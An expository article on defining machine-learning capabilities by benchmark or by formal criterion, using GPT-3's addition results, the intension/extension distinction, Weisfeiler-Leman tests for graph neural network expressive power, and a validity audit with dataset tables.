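# Defining machine-learning capabilities by benchmark or by formal criterion

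## What it means to define a capability

In machine learning, a capability is something a model can do, such as adding integers or transcribing speech. Any claim that a model has a capability depends on a definition of that capability, even if nobody has written one down. Researchers use two main kinds of definition. A formal criterion is a condition, often a mathematical one, that a model must satisfy to have the capability. Under a benchmark definition, a model has the capability if it scores well on a particular set of questions with a particular scoring rule.

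"This model can add two-digit integers" is one of the simplest capability claims. If "two-digit" also includes smaller numbers, so that each integer lies between 0 and 99, the formal criterion is that for every a and b in that range, the model answers a + b when asked for their sum. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 such pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately, and the model fails the criterion if it gets any of them wrong.

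*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested two-digit addition with 2,000 random sums. The researchers drew both numbers from the range 0 to 99, phrased each problem as an English question ("What is 48 plus 76?") and accepted only the exact answer. With some solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 100%. If the capability is defined by this benchmark, GPT-3 could add two-digit integers. The score is also strong evidence that GPT-3 met the formal criterion of answering all 10,000 pairs correctly, but it isn't proof, because 2,000 draws cover at most a fifth of the pairs. If a model were wrong on ten pairs, the chance that 2,000 independent draws would miss all ten would be (1 − 10/10,000)^2,000, or about 14%. If it were wrong on only one, the chance would be about 82%.

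### Intension and extension

Writers on benchmarks often describe this choice with two words from philosophy. The extension of an expression is the set of things it applies to, and its intension is the concept it expresses. Bealer's encyclopedia entry *Intensional entities* uses the standard pair of examples, "creature with a kidney" and "creature with a heart". The two phrases apply to the same animals but mean different things. Creatures with kidneys necessarily have kidneys, while creatures with hearts have kidneys only as a matter of fact, and we can imagine one that lacks them. On the usual view, an intension, together with the facts about the world, determines an extension. The reverse doesn't hold, since a list of animals doesn't show which of the two phrases somebody had in mind.

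An intensional definition gives the condition for belonging to a category, and an extensional definition lists the category's members. Someone could define "Baltic state" extensionally by naming Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, but any list of even numbers would leave most of them out.

Definitions also differ in how closely they match what they define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. A stricter standard also requires the right meaning. Defining a creature with a heart as a creature with a kidney is only extensionally adequate. Defining an equilateral triangle as one with three equal angles is intensionally adequate, because geometry rules out any exception, but the two phrases still differ in meaning, as the same encyclopedia's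 *Intensional Logic* notes.

These grades are useful for judging a benchmark. If every existing model that passes the 2,000-sum test can add all 10,000 pairs, and every model that fails can't, the benchmark definition has no actual counterexamples. A possible one is still easy to build, because a program that stores the 2,000 questions with their answers and replies "7" to everything else would pass without being able to add. Such far-fetched cases might not matter for a definition of "Baltic state", but they matter for a benchmark because developers keep producing new models, often with a known benchmark as the target, and a counterexample that was only possible last year may exist by now.

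### Tasks, datasets and benchmarks

*Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) applies the philosophers' distinction to research on language processing. Schlangen defines a language task as a mapping from inputs to outputs in which at least one side contains natural language. Researchers usually describe the task in words, for example "translate this sentence", which he calls the intensional description. They usually also specify it extensionally, with a dataset of input-output pairs.

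To build a dataset from a task description, researchers need correct answers. A computer can generate any number of correct sums, but no program can produce the correct answers for most language tasks, so researchers have to turn the description into instructions for human annotators. This rewording can change the task considerably. In Schlangen's example, the task is to classify entailment between sentences, that is, whether one sentence follows from another, but the annotators are asked to mark whether a situation that sentence A describes well is one that sentence B could normally describe too.

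He therefore asks that a dataset be both verified and validated. Verifying it means checking that each pair is correct according to the description. Validating it means arguing that the pairs exemplify the task well, which is harder and has no standard procedure. A dataset made up only of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification, but it exemplifies describing giraffes better than describing images. The same problem can arise with addition. A list of 2,000 sums like 12 + 34 and 51 + 27, in which no column adds up to more than 9, could be free of errors but never require the model to carry.

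In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how the field makes and uses datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) adopted the distinction and extended it beyond language. In speech recognition, the intensional definition is that the output transcribes the audio in the input, and the extensional definition is the set of recordings and transcripts in the dataset. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) still describes a task as a mapping that datasets define extensionally.

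An intensional description can be imprecise. For addition it is exact, because addition is a mathematically defined function. For translation it requires only that the output be a translation of the input, and nobody has reduced "translation" to a formula. A formal criterion is therefore an unusually strict kind of intensional description, and replacing a benchmark with a definition in words does not by itself add rigour.

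*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a combination of data and a metric that represents one or more tasks or abilities, and that a research community adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric condenses a model's many answers into one number, which for the sums is the percentage of exactly correct answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, breaks down the mathematics benchmark GSM8K in the same way. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the reference answer.

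### Three sets that people call extensional

"Extensional" has come to cover three different sets, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

The extension of a task, in the strict sense, is the full set of its correct input-output pairs. For two-digit addition, this set has 10,000 entries, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 99 + 99 = 198. Requiring a model to match every entry is the same as requiring it to meet the formal criterion, and a tester could check the whole table. For addition without a limit on size, the table is infinite, so only the formal criterion can be used.

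The dataset is much smaller than the task. In an earlier paper, *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019), Schlangen writes the task as a mapping L and the dataset as X = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ)}. He assumes that if a pair (x, y) belongs to X, then y = L(x). The converse need not hold, so the dataset may omit correct pairs, including whole kinds of them. He allows the set of possible inputs to be infinite, while the dataset has only m pairs. Bean and colleagues make the same point about current benchmarks, whose items they treat as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. A dataset alone therefore never determines its task. The 2,000 sums agree with addition, but they agree equally well with a function that matches addition on those 2,000 problems and gives 0 everywhere else. They are a dataset for addition because of the description that comes with them.

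The extension of a task is a set of input-output pairs, whereas the extension of a capability, such as "can add two-digit integers", is a set of models. A strictly extensional definition of the capability would therefore be a list of model names, which would be useless because it could not be used to judge any model that appeared later. A benchmark definition instead states a condition that picks out the models, such as "scores at least 99% on benchmark B". *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* (Subramonian, Williams and colleagues, 2023) proposes a definition of this kind for graph neural networks, which take networks of connected points as input, and calls it extensional. In philosophers' usage, it is an intensional definition that mentions a dataset.

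The online guide Philosophy Pages counts a definition as an attempt to identify a term's intension even when it gives an operational procedure for deciding where the term applies. A benchmark definition fits that description well. It most closely resembles an operational definition, which identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it, such as defining temperature as whatever a thermometer reads. Calling a benchmark definition "extensional" is acceptable as long as readers remember that the word refers to the list of examples inside the definition.

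A 2026 programming challenge run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos defines addition by benchmark. Entrants compete to build the smallest transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, that can add two 10-digit numbers. To qualify, a network must get at least 99% of 10,000 held-back test sums right. There are more than 10^19 pairs of 10-digit numbers, so a network that got 1% of them wrong would make hundreds of quadrillions of mistakes and could still qualify, though by the formal criterion it cannot add. The looser rule is sensible for a contest about size, because the organiser needs a test that anyone can run in a reasonable time and nobody will rely on the winning network for real arithmetic.

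### What the score is evidence of

A construct is a property, such as intelligence, that nobody can observe directly and researchers must infer from things they can measure. Whether "can add two-digit integers" names a construct depends on what the phrase means. If it means only that the model gives correct answers, it hardly names a construct, because a tester could check all 10,000 questions. But many people who say that a model can add also mean that it has a procedure for adding that would work just as well on numbers nobody has tried. In that sense the capability is a construct, and the model's answers are only evidence of it.

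Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as how far its score provides evidence for claims about the ability in question, while Raji and colleagues define it as how well the data and metric represent a task. These definitions involve two inferences, either of which can fail. A tester generalizes from a model's performance on 2,000 sums to all two-digit addition, and then perhaps infers that the model grasps how adding works. Schlangen states the assumption behind the second inference, that an agent must possess certain capabilities to be good at a task. If a model can do well without them, its score is weak evidence that it has them. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

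Taken literally, a benchmark definition makes being able to add the same thing as scoring 99% on the test. A high score then cannot mislead anyone about whether a model can add, and a program that stores the test's answers can add. Few people will accept that second conclusion. Those who reject it are treating the benchmark as a measurement of something else, and they need to explain what it measures.

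The definition of a capability determines what counts as evidence for it. Under the formal criterion, a single wrong sum refutes the claim that a model can add. A sample of correct sums isn't enough to establish the claim, which requires an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof about the model. Under a benchmark definition, whether the model can add depends only on its test score, so mistakes on sums outside the test don't count. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same result. GPT-3 scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, so it could add three-digit integers if the pass mark was 80%, but not if it was 99%. By the formal criterion it could not add them, because it got roughly 400 sums wrong.

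GPT-3's accuracy fell to 9–10% on five-digit problems. If adding means following a procedure, that result casts doubt even on its perfect two-digit score, because carrying works the same way at any length. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3 often failed to carry a 1, and takes this as a hint that the model was attempting the calculation rather than reciting a table. That is a reasonable guess, but a model that matched patterns column by column would presumably drop carries too.

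Either definition also has to specify the prompt, any tools the model may use, and the method of sampling answers. GPT-3 did somewhat worse with one solved example or none in the prompt than with several. A model that may use a calculator can add, but in a sense that few people would find interesting. In a formal criterion, even the order of the words matters. "There is one prompt that works for every pair" is a much stronger claim than "for every pair there is some prompt that works", because the second could be true if each prompt simply contained the answer.

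Language models have since improved a great deal at arithmetic. De Leeuw (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, regards plain five-digit addition as a simple task for leading models, but adds that studies of whether such models have generalised or memorised support both conclusions. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that some models adept at ordinary sums broke the rule that A + B equals B + A, and did poorly when problems contained unfamiliar symbols. A model that breaks the rule fails the formal criterion, because if its two answers differ, at least one is wrong. A tester can know this without working out the sum. Poor performance with unfamiliar symbols is harder to interpret. Neither a criterion about integers written in ordinary digits nor a benchmark of ordinary sums covers it, so it counts against "this model can add" only if that claim already meant that the model has the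 procedure.

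## Stating a formal criterion: how the expressive power of graph networks is defined

Unlike addition, most properties of machine-learning models have no ready-made formal criterion, so researchers have to devise one. One of the most studied examples is the expressive power of graph neural networks, which is roughly the range of functions a network design could represent with suitable parameters. Since 2018, researchers have usually defined it by which pairs of graphs the design can tell apart.

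### Graphs and isomorphism

A graph is a finite set of nodes together with a set of edges, each joining two different nodes. Chemists can treat a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In a social network, the nodes are people and the edges are friendships. A graph's structure depends only on which nodes are connected, so moving the nodes around a drawing or numbering them in another order doesn't change it.

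Two graphs are isomorphic if they have the same structure. Formally, graphs G and H are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching φ pairs the nodes of G with the nodes of H so that u and v share an edge in G if and only if φ(u) and φ(v) share an edge in H. The path 1–2–3–4 is isomorphic to the path b–d–a–c, because matching 1 with b, 2 with d, 3 with a and 4 with c preserves every edge. It isn't isomorphic to a four-node star, because the star's centre has three neighbours and no node of the path does.

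Finding such a matching, or ruling one out, can be hard. Two 20-node graphs have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings. László Babai proved that an algorithm can be far faster than trying them all, but its running time still grows slightly faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes. As of October 2026, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-produced proofs, listed no polynomial-time algorithm for the problem in the titles of its theoretical computer science results. Subramonian and colleagues call the problem NP-intermediate, meaning that it is in NP and has no polynomial-time algorithm, but isn't among the hardest problems in NP. Nobody has proved that, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Najem and Mouawad (2026) note in *Finding Graph Isomorphisms in Heated Spaces in Almost No Time* that highly symmetric graphs are especially hard.

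### Message passing

A graph neural network takes a graph as input and produces a list of numbers, or vector, for each node or for the whole graph. In the most common design, called message passing, every node starts with a vector of features, such as the type of atom. Each layer of the network then updates every node's vector from its own current vector and those of its neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer k as

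hₖ(v) = COMBINE(hₖ₋₁(v), AGGREGATE({{hₖ₋₁(u) : u ∈ N(v)}}))

Here N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and the double braces denote a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain repeats. AGGREGATE might add or average the neighbours' vectors, and COMBINE merges the result with the node's own vector. Training adjusts the parameters inside these functions. A final function called READOUT pools all the nodes' vectors into one vector for the whole graph, for example by adding them.

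None of these steps depends on how the nodes are numbered, so isomorphic graphs always get the same output. Graphs that aren't isomorphic may also get the same output, which is a limitation. Yang (2026) explains in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that this matters whatever the network is used for, because once two graphs have the same representation, no later stage that works from the representation alone can separate them. For example, if a network gives a poisonous molecule and a harmless one the same vector, a classifier that uses only that vector must get at least one of them wrong.

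Xu and colleagues measure the expressive power of graph networks against the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, an old and fast test that distinguishes most pairs of non-isomorphic graphs. They chose this over the stricter requirement of different outputs for every such pair because a network that met that requirement would solve the graph isomorphism problem.

### The 1-WL test

Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published the test in 1968. Its simplest version, 1-WL, gives each node a colour and then repeatedly refines the colours. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. In round t, node v gets the colour

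cₜ(v) = HASH(cₜ₋₁(v), {{cₜ₋₁(u) : u ∈ N(v)}})

HASH is a function that gives different inputs different colours. Two nodes therefore get the same colour only if, in the previous round, they had the same colour and the same number of neighbours of each colour. To compare two graphs, a program runs the procedure on both at once and counts the nodes of each colour. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are not isomorphic. If a round produces no additional colours, the program stops.

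The four-node path and the four-node star each have three edges. All nodes start white. In the first round, a white node with one white neighbour turns red, one with two white neighbours turns blue, and one with three turns green. The path's two ends turn red and its two middle nodes turn blue, while the star's three leaves turn red and its centre turns green. The colour counts differ after one round, so 1-WL has separated the graphs.

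The test cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from a graph made of two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all of them turn blue in the first round. In every later round, each node is still a blue node with two blue neighbours, so the colours never differ between the graphs.

| Graph | Start | After round 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-node path | 4 white | 2 red, 2 blue | Separated from the star |
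| Four-node star | 4 white | 3 red, 1 green | Separated from the path |
| Six-node cycle | 6 white | 6 blue | Not separated from the triangles |
| Two triangles | 6 white | 6 blue | Not separated from the cycle |

The colours don't show that one graph is in two pieces and the other isn't, though a person would see this at once. They record only what can be reached by walking outward from a node, and in both graphs every step offers two choices. So although different counts prove that two graphs aren't isomorphic, equal counts don't prove that they are. 1-WL can also fail to distinguish structurally different nodes within one graph. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a graph made up of a triangle and a separate four-node cycle, in which all seven nodes get the same colour.

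### The limit on message passing

Message passing and 1-WL both update a node from its own state and the multiset of its neighbours' states, but the network uses a trainable function where 1-WL uses HASH. Xu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues independently proved that message-passing networks can't distinguish two graphs if 1-WL can't. In Morris and colleagues' version, two nodes with the same colour after t rounds of 1-WL have the same vector after t layers, whatever the network's weights.

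Suppose two nodes have the same colour after round t. HASH gives different inputs different colours, so the two nodes had matching colours after the previous round, and so did their neighbours. If nodes with matching colours also had matching vectors at that stage, layer t receives identical inputs at the two nodes and must produce identical outputs. Nodes with the same initial colour have the same initial vector by assumption, so by induction matching colours imply matching vectors at every layer. All twelve nodes in the cycle and the triangles therefore have the same vector at every depth. READOUT receives six copies of that vector from each graph and must return the same answer for both.

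Some networks reach the limit. Xu and colleagues show that a network with enough layers separates everything 1-WL separates if its functions are injective, which means that they never map different inputs to the same output. They built a simple design with this property, the Graph Isomorphism Network or GIN, whose update rule is

hₖ(v) = MLP((1 + ε) · hₖ₋₁(v) + Σ hₖ₋₁(u))

The sum runs over v's neighbours, MLP is a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a number that can be fixed or learned.

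The choice of a sum matters because averaging can lose differences that 1-WL detects. If every node of the path and the star starts with the number 1 and each layer averages the neighbours' numbers, every node keeps the number 1 and the network can't separate the two graphs. Taking the maximum fails in the same way. Adding up the neighbours' numbers gives 1, 2, 2, 1 on the path and 3, 1, 1, 1 on the star. These lists differ, but both total 6, so a READOUT that only added them couldn't separate the graphs. If the network squares each number first, the totals are 10 and 12, and an MLP can learn a function that makes the totals differ in this way.

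The two papers' positive results differ slightly. Morris and colleagues prove that, for any given graph and number of rounds, suitable weights exist. Xu and colleagues give a condition under which a single network with enough layers works for every pair of graphs that 1-WL can separate. This is stronger, but their proof that sums can supply the injective functions assumes that features come from a countable set, such as the whole numbers, and that the number of neighbours per node is bounded.

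### What kind of claim this is

The claim that no message-passing network can separate a six-node cycle from two triangles covers infinitely many networks, with any number of layers, any choice of weights and any training method. Experiments could never establish it. Even if a thousand trained networks all failed on this pair, the cause could still be bad training or too few layers. The proof rules out both explanations. It also applies to all graphs, including those too large to test.

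A proof can contain mistakes, but people can check it line by line, and increasingly so can computers. Yang formalised two theorems in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The same paper reports that the proposed method separated 359 of the 400 graph pairs in the BREC benchmark. Unlike the theorems, which apply to every graph of the specified kinds, this result applies only to those 400 pairs.

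The positive half of the criterion is easier to misread because it is about an architecture, which Subramonian and colleagues define as the operations in each layer and the types of activation between layers. An instantiation also has a specific number of layers and specific parameter values. "GIN can separate the path from the star" means that some instantiation of GIN separates them. A GIN whose parameters are all zero gives both graphs the same output, even though its architecture is as expressive as message passing allows. "This model can add two-digit integers", by contrast, was a claim about one trained model. Expressive power in this sense is closer to what is possible with an architecture, and the theorems don't guarantee that training will find the right parameters.

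The limit also depends on the information nodes start with. Subramonian and colleagues note that the comparison with 1-WL assumes that nodes lack informative features. If each node carried a different number, a network could easily detect that a three-step walk in a triangle returns to its starting point, but renumbering the same graph could then change the output. *Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks with Hierarchical Node Individualization* (Soeteman and ten Cate, 2025) describes a compromise in which the network attaches random features to the nodes. Such networks can separate any two non-isomorphic graphs, but their outputs for two copies of one graph have the same probability distribution rather than being identical.

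### k-WL and the cost of moving up

Researchers who want more than 1-WL usually turn to k-WL, which colours ordered lists of k nodes instead of single nodes. The starting colour of a list records which of its entries are the same node and which share an edge. In each round, the procedure takes a list s, replaces its first entry with every node of the graph in turn, and collects the colours of the resulting lists in a multiset M₁. It does the same for each other position, and then sets

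cₜ(s) = HASH(cₜ₋₁(s), M₁, …, Mₖ)

With k = 3, the starting colours distinguish the cycle from the two triangles before the first round. Each triangle gives six ordered lists of three mutually adjacent nodes, so the two triangles have twelve lists with that starting colour, while the cycle has none.

The 1-WL and 2-WL tests separate exactly the same pairs of graphs. In 1992, Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman proved that the hierarchy is strict from there up. For every k ≥ 2, (k + 1)-WL separates every pair that k-WL does and some that it doesn't, so no fixed k separates all non-isomorphic graphs.

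Yang illustrates 3-WL's limit with two 16-node graphs. In the rook graph, the nodes are the squares of a 4 × 4 chessboard, and an edge joins two squares if a rook can move between them in one move. Every node has six neighbours, and every pair of nodes has exactly two neighbours in common. The Shrikhande graph has the same properties, and 3-WL can't separate the two, even though only the rook graph contains groups of four mutually adjacent nodes (its four rows and four columns).

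Each step up the hierarchy takes much more memory. On a graph with 100 nodes, 1-WL stores 100 colours, 3-WL a million and 4-WL 100 million, because k-WL colours every list of k nodes and a graph with n nodes has n^k of them. Morris and colleagues used the hierarchy to design networks called k-GNNs, and saved memory by working with unordered sets of k nodes. A 100-node graph has only 161,700 sets of three. Their theorems therefore match k-GNNs to a version of k-WL that colours sets, a detail that later summaries tend to omit.

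Papers also number these tests differently. An older "folklore" version of the procedure above, often written k-FWL, inserts the same new node into every position at once and records the k resulting colours together, which preserves more information. For k ≥ 3, (k − 1)-FWL is exactly as powerful as k-WL and needs less storage because it colours shorter lists. Some papers, however, call the folklore version "k-WL". Subramonian and colleagues compare k-GNNs with k-WL, while Soeteman and ten Cate credit the same networks with the power of (k − 1)-WL. These statements are consistent, but readers need to know which convention each paper uses. A network "as powerful as 2-WL" is strictly more powerful than ordinary message passing under the folklore convention, but no more powerful under the other.

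The hierarchy doesn't rank every method, either. Yang studies running 3-WL on a graph's line graph, which has a node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. On connected graphs other than the triangle and the three-leaf star, this method separates every pair that 3-WL separates on the original graphs, as well as others, including the rook and Shrikhande graphs. But neither this method nor 4-WL is stronger than the other, since each separates some pairs that the other doesn't.

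### Rival criteria

"Expressive power" can reasonably mean something other than the ability to separate graphs. When Subramonian and colleagues asked 18 practitioners to define it, 13 described the ability to distinguish non-isomorphic graphs and six described the ability to approximate any function on graphs, so at least one person gave both definitions.

An architecture is called universal if it can approximate every function on graphs that doesn't depend on node numbering. Universality and separation are closely linked, as the title of a paper cited in *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?* (2020) suggests: *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*. A universal network can separate any two non-isomorphic graphs G and H, because it can approximate the function that gives 1 for G and 0 for H. Conversely, if a network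 gives every non-isomorphic graph in a finite collection a different vector, a large enough final stage can map those vectors to any chosen outputs. The two criteria therefore agree on networks that separate every pair of non-isomorphic graphs. Universality doesn't distinguish among the other networks, because it is a yes-or-no property. Every message-passing network fails it, including both GIN and the averaging network that can't distinguish a path from a star.

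Logicians ask which properties of a node a network can detect. Soeteman and ten Cate use graded modal logic, a formal language whose formulas combine node labels with "and", "not" and "at least k neighbours satisfy …". For example, one formula is true of a node if the node has at least two neighbours and all its neighbours carry the label p. Earlier work had shown that this logic, 1-WL and message-passing networks distinguish exactly the same pairs of nodes, and that for each formula there is a network that computes it.

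The converse holds only if the number of neighbours is limited. Without a limit, a network can check whether most of a node's neighbours carry the label p by adding 1 for each neighbour that does and subtracting 1 for each that doesn't. No single formula expresses this for nodes with arbitrarily many neighbours, because the counting thresholds in any formula have a maximum. So the networks and the logic can separate the same nodes, but the networks can also compute properties that no single formula expresses.

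Logic can also be used to identify what a graph network can't express and to design one that can. Graded modal logic can't express "this node lies on a triangle", but an extension with a name, x, for the current node can express it as "three steps from x can lead back to x". Soeteman and ten Cate designed networks to match this extension. These networks mark one node, run message passing on the marked graph, and repeat this for every node. Nesting the marks up to a depth d gives another strict hierarchy, and depth n is enough to separate all graphs with n nodes. The networks save memory by storing only (d + 1) · n vectors at a time, but they take longer to run because the number of messages in each layer can grow as fast as n^(d+2).

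A third approach counts homomorphisms from small graphs, called patterns. A homomorphism from a pattern F to a graph G maps each node of F to a node of G so that connected nodes stay connected, though several nodes of F may map to the same node of G. In *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks*, Gai, Du and colleagues (2025) use a criterion that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It describes an architecture by the largest family of patterns that meets one condition: the architecture gives two graphs the same output exactly when every pattern in the family has the same number of homomorphisms into both.

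For ordinary message passing, the family is the set of all trees, which are connected graphs without cycles. The earlier examples fit this criterion. A three-node path has 10 homomorphisms into the four-node path and 12 into the star. Any tree with m nodes has 6 × 2^(m−1) homomorphisms into the six-node cycle and the same number into the two triangles, because either graph has six places for the tree's first node and two for each node after that. A triangle would separate these two graphs, since it has 12 homomorphisms into the two triangles and none into the cycle, but it isn't a tree.

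This criterion is more detailed than the k-WL hierarchy. Gai and colleagues applied it to networks that use a graph's spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues of the matrix that records its edges, together with related information. In the k-WL hierarchy, these networks lie strictly between 1-WL and 2-FWL, which is a wide range. Their homomorphism family is exactly the set of "parallel trees", graphs made by replacing each edge of a tree with one or more paths between the same two endpoints. From this, Gai and colleagues deduced that the networks can count all cycles of up to seven nodes. However, such a family may not exist for every architecture, and proving that one does can be difficult.

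Other proposals grade networks by whether they can detect nodes or edges whose removal would disconnect the graph, or adapt k-WL so that physical symmetries such as rotation and reflection don't affect its result. Making a definition formal therefore doesn't guarantee that there will be only one. Spectral networks, for example, are not universal, but they are stronger than 1-WL and can count every cycle that many applications would need, so whether they are "expressive" depends on the criterion. Mathematicians can often prove how formal criteria relate to one another, as they did for 1-WL, graded modal logic and tree counts, but they can't prove which criterion corresponds to what practitioners want from a network.

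## Checking whether a formal criterion matches the property people care about

Subramonian and colleagues investigated whether k-WL matches what people mean by expressive power and what they need from a network. They treated comparison with k-WL as a measuring instrument and evaluated it the way social scientists evaluate questionnaires and exam scores. They also surveyed practitioners and checked how much 1-WL fails to distinguish in popular datasets. The same steps would work for other formal criteria.

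### Measurement modelling

When social scientists study a construct such as socioeconomic status, they use a measurement model to state how it relates to what they can observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends this practice to computer scientists. In its simplest example, a researcher equates socioeconomic status with income. Writing this assumption down lets other people test it, and it fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

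A bad assumption can do harm even if every prediction is accurate. Some US health-care programmes choose patients for extra help by predicting who will need the most care, using future costs as the measure of need. Equally sick patients cost less if they have poor access to care, so even accurate cost predictions understate their need. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average.

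Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability (whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). They divide validity into seven aspects, one of which has three parts, and they treat it as a matter of degree that has to be argued for. The table gives a simplified version of the question each aspect raises, with Subramonian and colleagues' verdict on k-WL.

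| Check | Question | Verdict on k-WL |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does repeating the measurement give the same result? | Yes, because the procedure is deterministic |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Usually |
| Content validity: contestedness | Do people understand the property differently? | Yes, once asked about details |
| Content validity: substantive | Does the measurement include everything relevant and nothing else? | Yes |
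| Content validity: structural | Does it capture how the observable things relate to the property? | Poorly |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with accepted measurements? | For some tasks |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up other properties? | Apparently |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that aren't part of it? | Not assessed |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people believe about the property? | Doubtful |
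| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | It has probably narrowed research |

Two of these verdicts are hard to reconcile. k-WL passes on substantive validity because it depends only on the architecture, and most people take expressive power to be a property of the architecture. It does poorly on structural validity partly because it leaves out the parameters a network learns, but that is a flaw only if "expressive power" means what trained networks can do. An auditor has to say which meaning applies before grading the criterion, as Jacobs and Wallach recommend for any contested construct.

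Convergent validity depends on the task. For a network that estimates the edit distance between two graphs, meaning the fewest edge additions and deletions that turn one into the other, it would help if graphs a short distance apart got similar vectors, but 1-WL doesn't track edit distance. It distinguishes a six-node cycle from the path left by deleting one edge, although the two graphs are only one edit apart. Turning the cycle into two separate triangles takes four edits, yet 1-WL gives those two graphs the same colours. A network exactly as powerful as 1-WL may therefore give the cycle and the path very different vectors, and it must give the cycle and the two triangles the same vector. For counting small patterns, k-WL is a much better guide, because an architecture at least as expressive as k-WL can count patterns of up to k nodes.

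### What practitioners mean by expressive power

Of the 18 practitioners surveyed, 14 had worked on proofs about expressive power and 17 had evaluated graph networks. Most of the definitions they gave in their own words were about telling non-isomorphic graphs apart, which suggests fairly broad agreement.

A more specific question was less informative. Respondents saw a list of statements and ticked those that matched their idea of expressive power. Ten ticked the statement that similar graphs can be mapped to proportionately similar representations, a property called isometry, and eight didn't. Subramonian and colleagues report that the eight said expressive power does not involve isometry, but people can leave a statement unticked without rejecting it. If the ten are right, k-WL misses part of expressive power, because it tests only whether two graphs differ, not by how much.

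On a scale from 1 to 6, respondents gave an average of 4.1 for how clearly the field defines expressive power, 3.7 for how consistently, and 3.6 for how relevant it is to real applications. They gave generalization, meaning performance on unseen graphs, a higher priority (5.0) than expressive power (4.2). The audit cites the survey as evidence that practitioners may put expressive power ahead of efficiency, robustness, fairness and privacy. The survey's averages support this for fairness and privacy, but not for efficiency and robustness, which both scored 4.6.

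The sample was small and self-selected. The researchers advertised on Twitter, Slack and mailing lists and inside a technology company, asked people to pass the survey on, and didn't pay respondents. Most respondents were researchers, and the sample skewed towards English speakers in the United States. Subramonian and colleagues argue that few people specialise in this topic, and that 18 respondents from a population of 70 would give a margin of error of 20 percentage points. The share who include isometry could then be from about 36% to 76%, but this range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. The survey is good evidence that specialists disagree, since a few people on each side are enough to show that, but it can't show which view is more common.

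### How much 1-WL separates in real datasets

Practitioners often assume that weak expressive power limits a network's performance on real tasks. To test this, Subramonian and colleagues examined nine datasets that influential papers had used to validate more expressive architectures. Six are collections of graphs, and the other three are citation networks where the task is to classify nodes. For each dataset, they counted how many instances were distinct up to isomorphism, and how many groups 1-WL divided them into after one, two and three rounds.

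| Dataset | Instances | Distinct instances | Groups after 1 round | Groups after 3 rounds | Best possible accuracy from 1-WL groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 1,000 | 537 | 537 | 537 | 88.60% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 1,500 | 387 | 387 | 387 | 63.27% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 2,000 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 1,069 | 99.73% |
| PTC_MR | 344 | 328 | 315 | 328 | 99.13% |
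| MUTAG | 188 | 175 | 90 | 171 | 100% |
| Cora | 2,708 | 2,693 | 2,693 | 2,693 | 100% |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 3,319 | 3,319 | 3,319 | 99.97% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 19,717 | 19,717 | 19,717 | 100% |

One round of 1-WL separates everything that isn't isomorphic in seven of the nine datasets. The audit's text lists only six, leaving out Cora, but Cora's counts match too. After three rounds, only MUTAG has anything left to separate, so 3-WL or 4-WL could separate almost nothing more.

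The last column comes from a lookup table, which is easiest to follow for IMDB-MULTI. Each of its 1,500 graphs shows which film actors in a small group have worked together, and the task is to name one of three genres. The nodes have no features, and the graphs have only 387 distinct structures. Of these, 288 occur once, so the other 1,212 graphs share 99 structures, or about 12 graphs per structure. A deterministic classifier that sees only structure must give the same answer for every graph with the same structure. Its best strategy is to choose the most common label for each one, which gives an accuracy of

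(1/N) · Σₛ maxᵧ n(s, y)

where N is the number of graphs and n(s, y) is the number of graphs with structure s and label y. If a structure occurs 12 times and its labels split 6, 4 and 2, the table gets six right. Over the whole dataset it gets 949 right, or 63.27%. All 551 errors fall among the graphs with a shared structure, where the table is right only about 55% of the time. No isomorphism test can raise this ceiling, because the graphs in each group really are isomorphic. To do better, a classifier would need information that the graphs don't contain, such as the actors' names.

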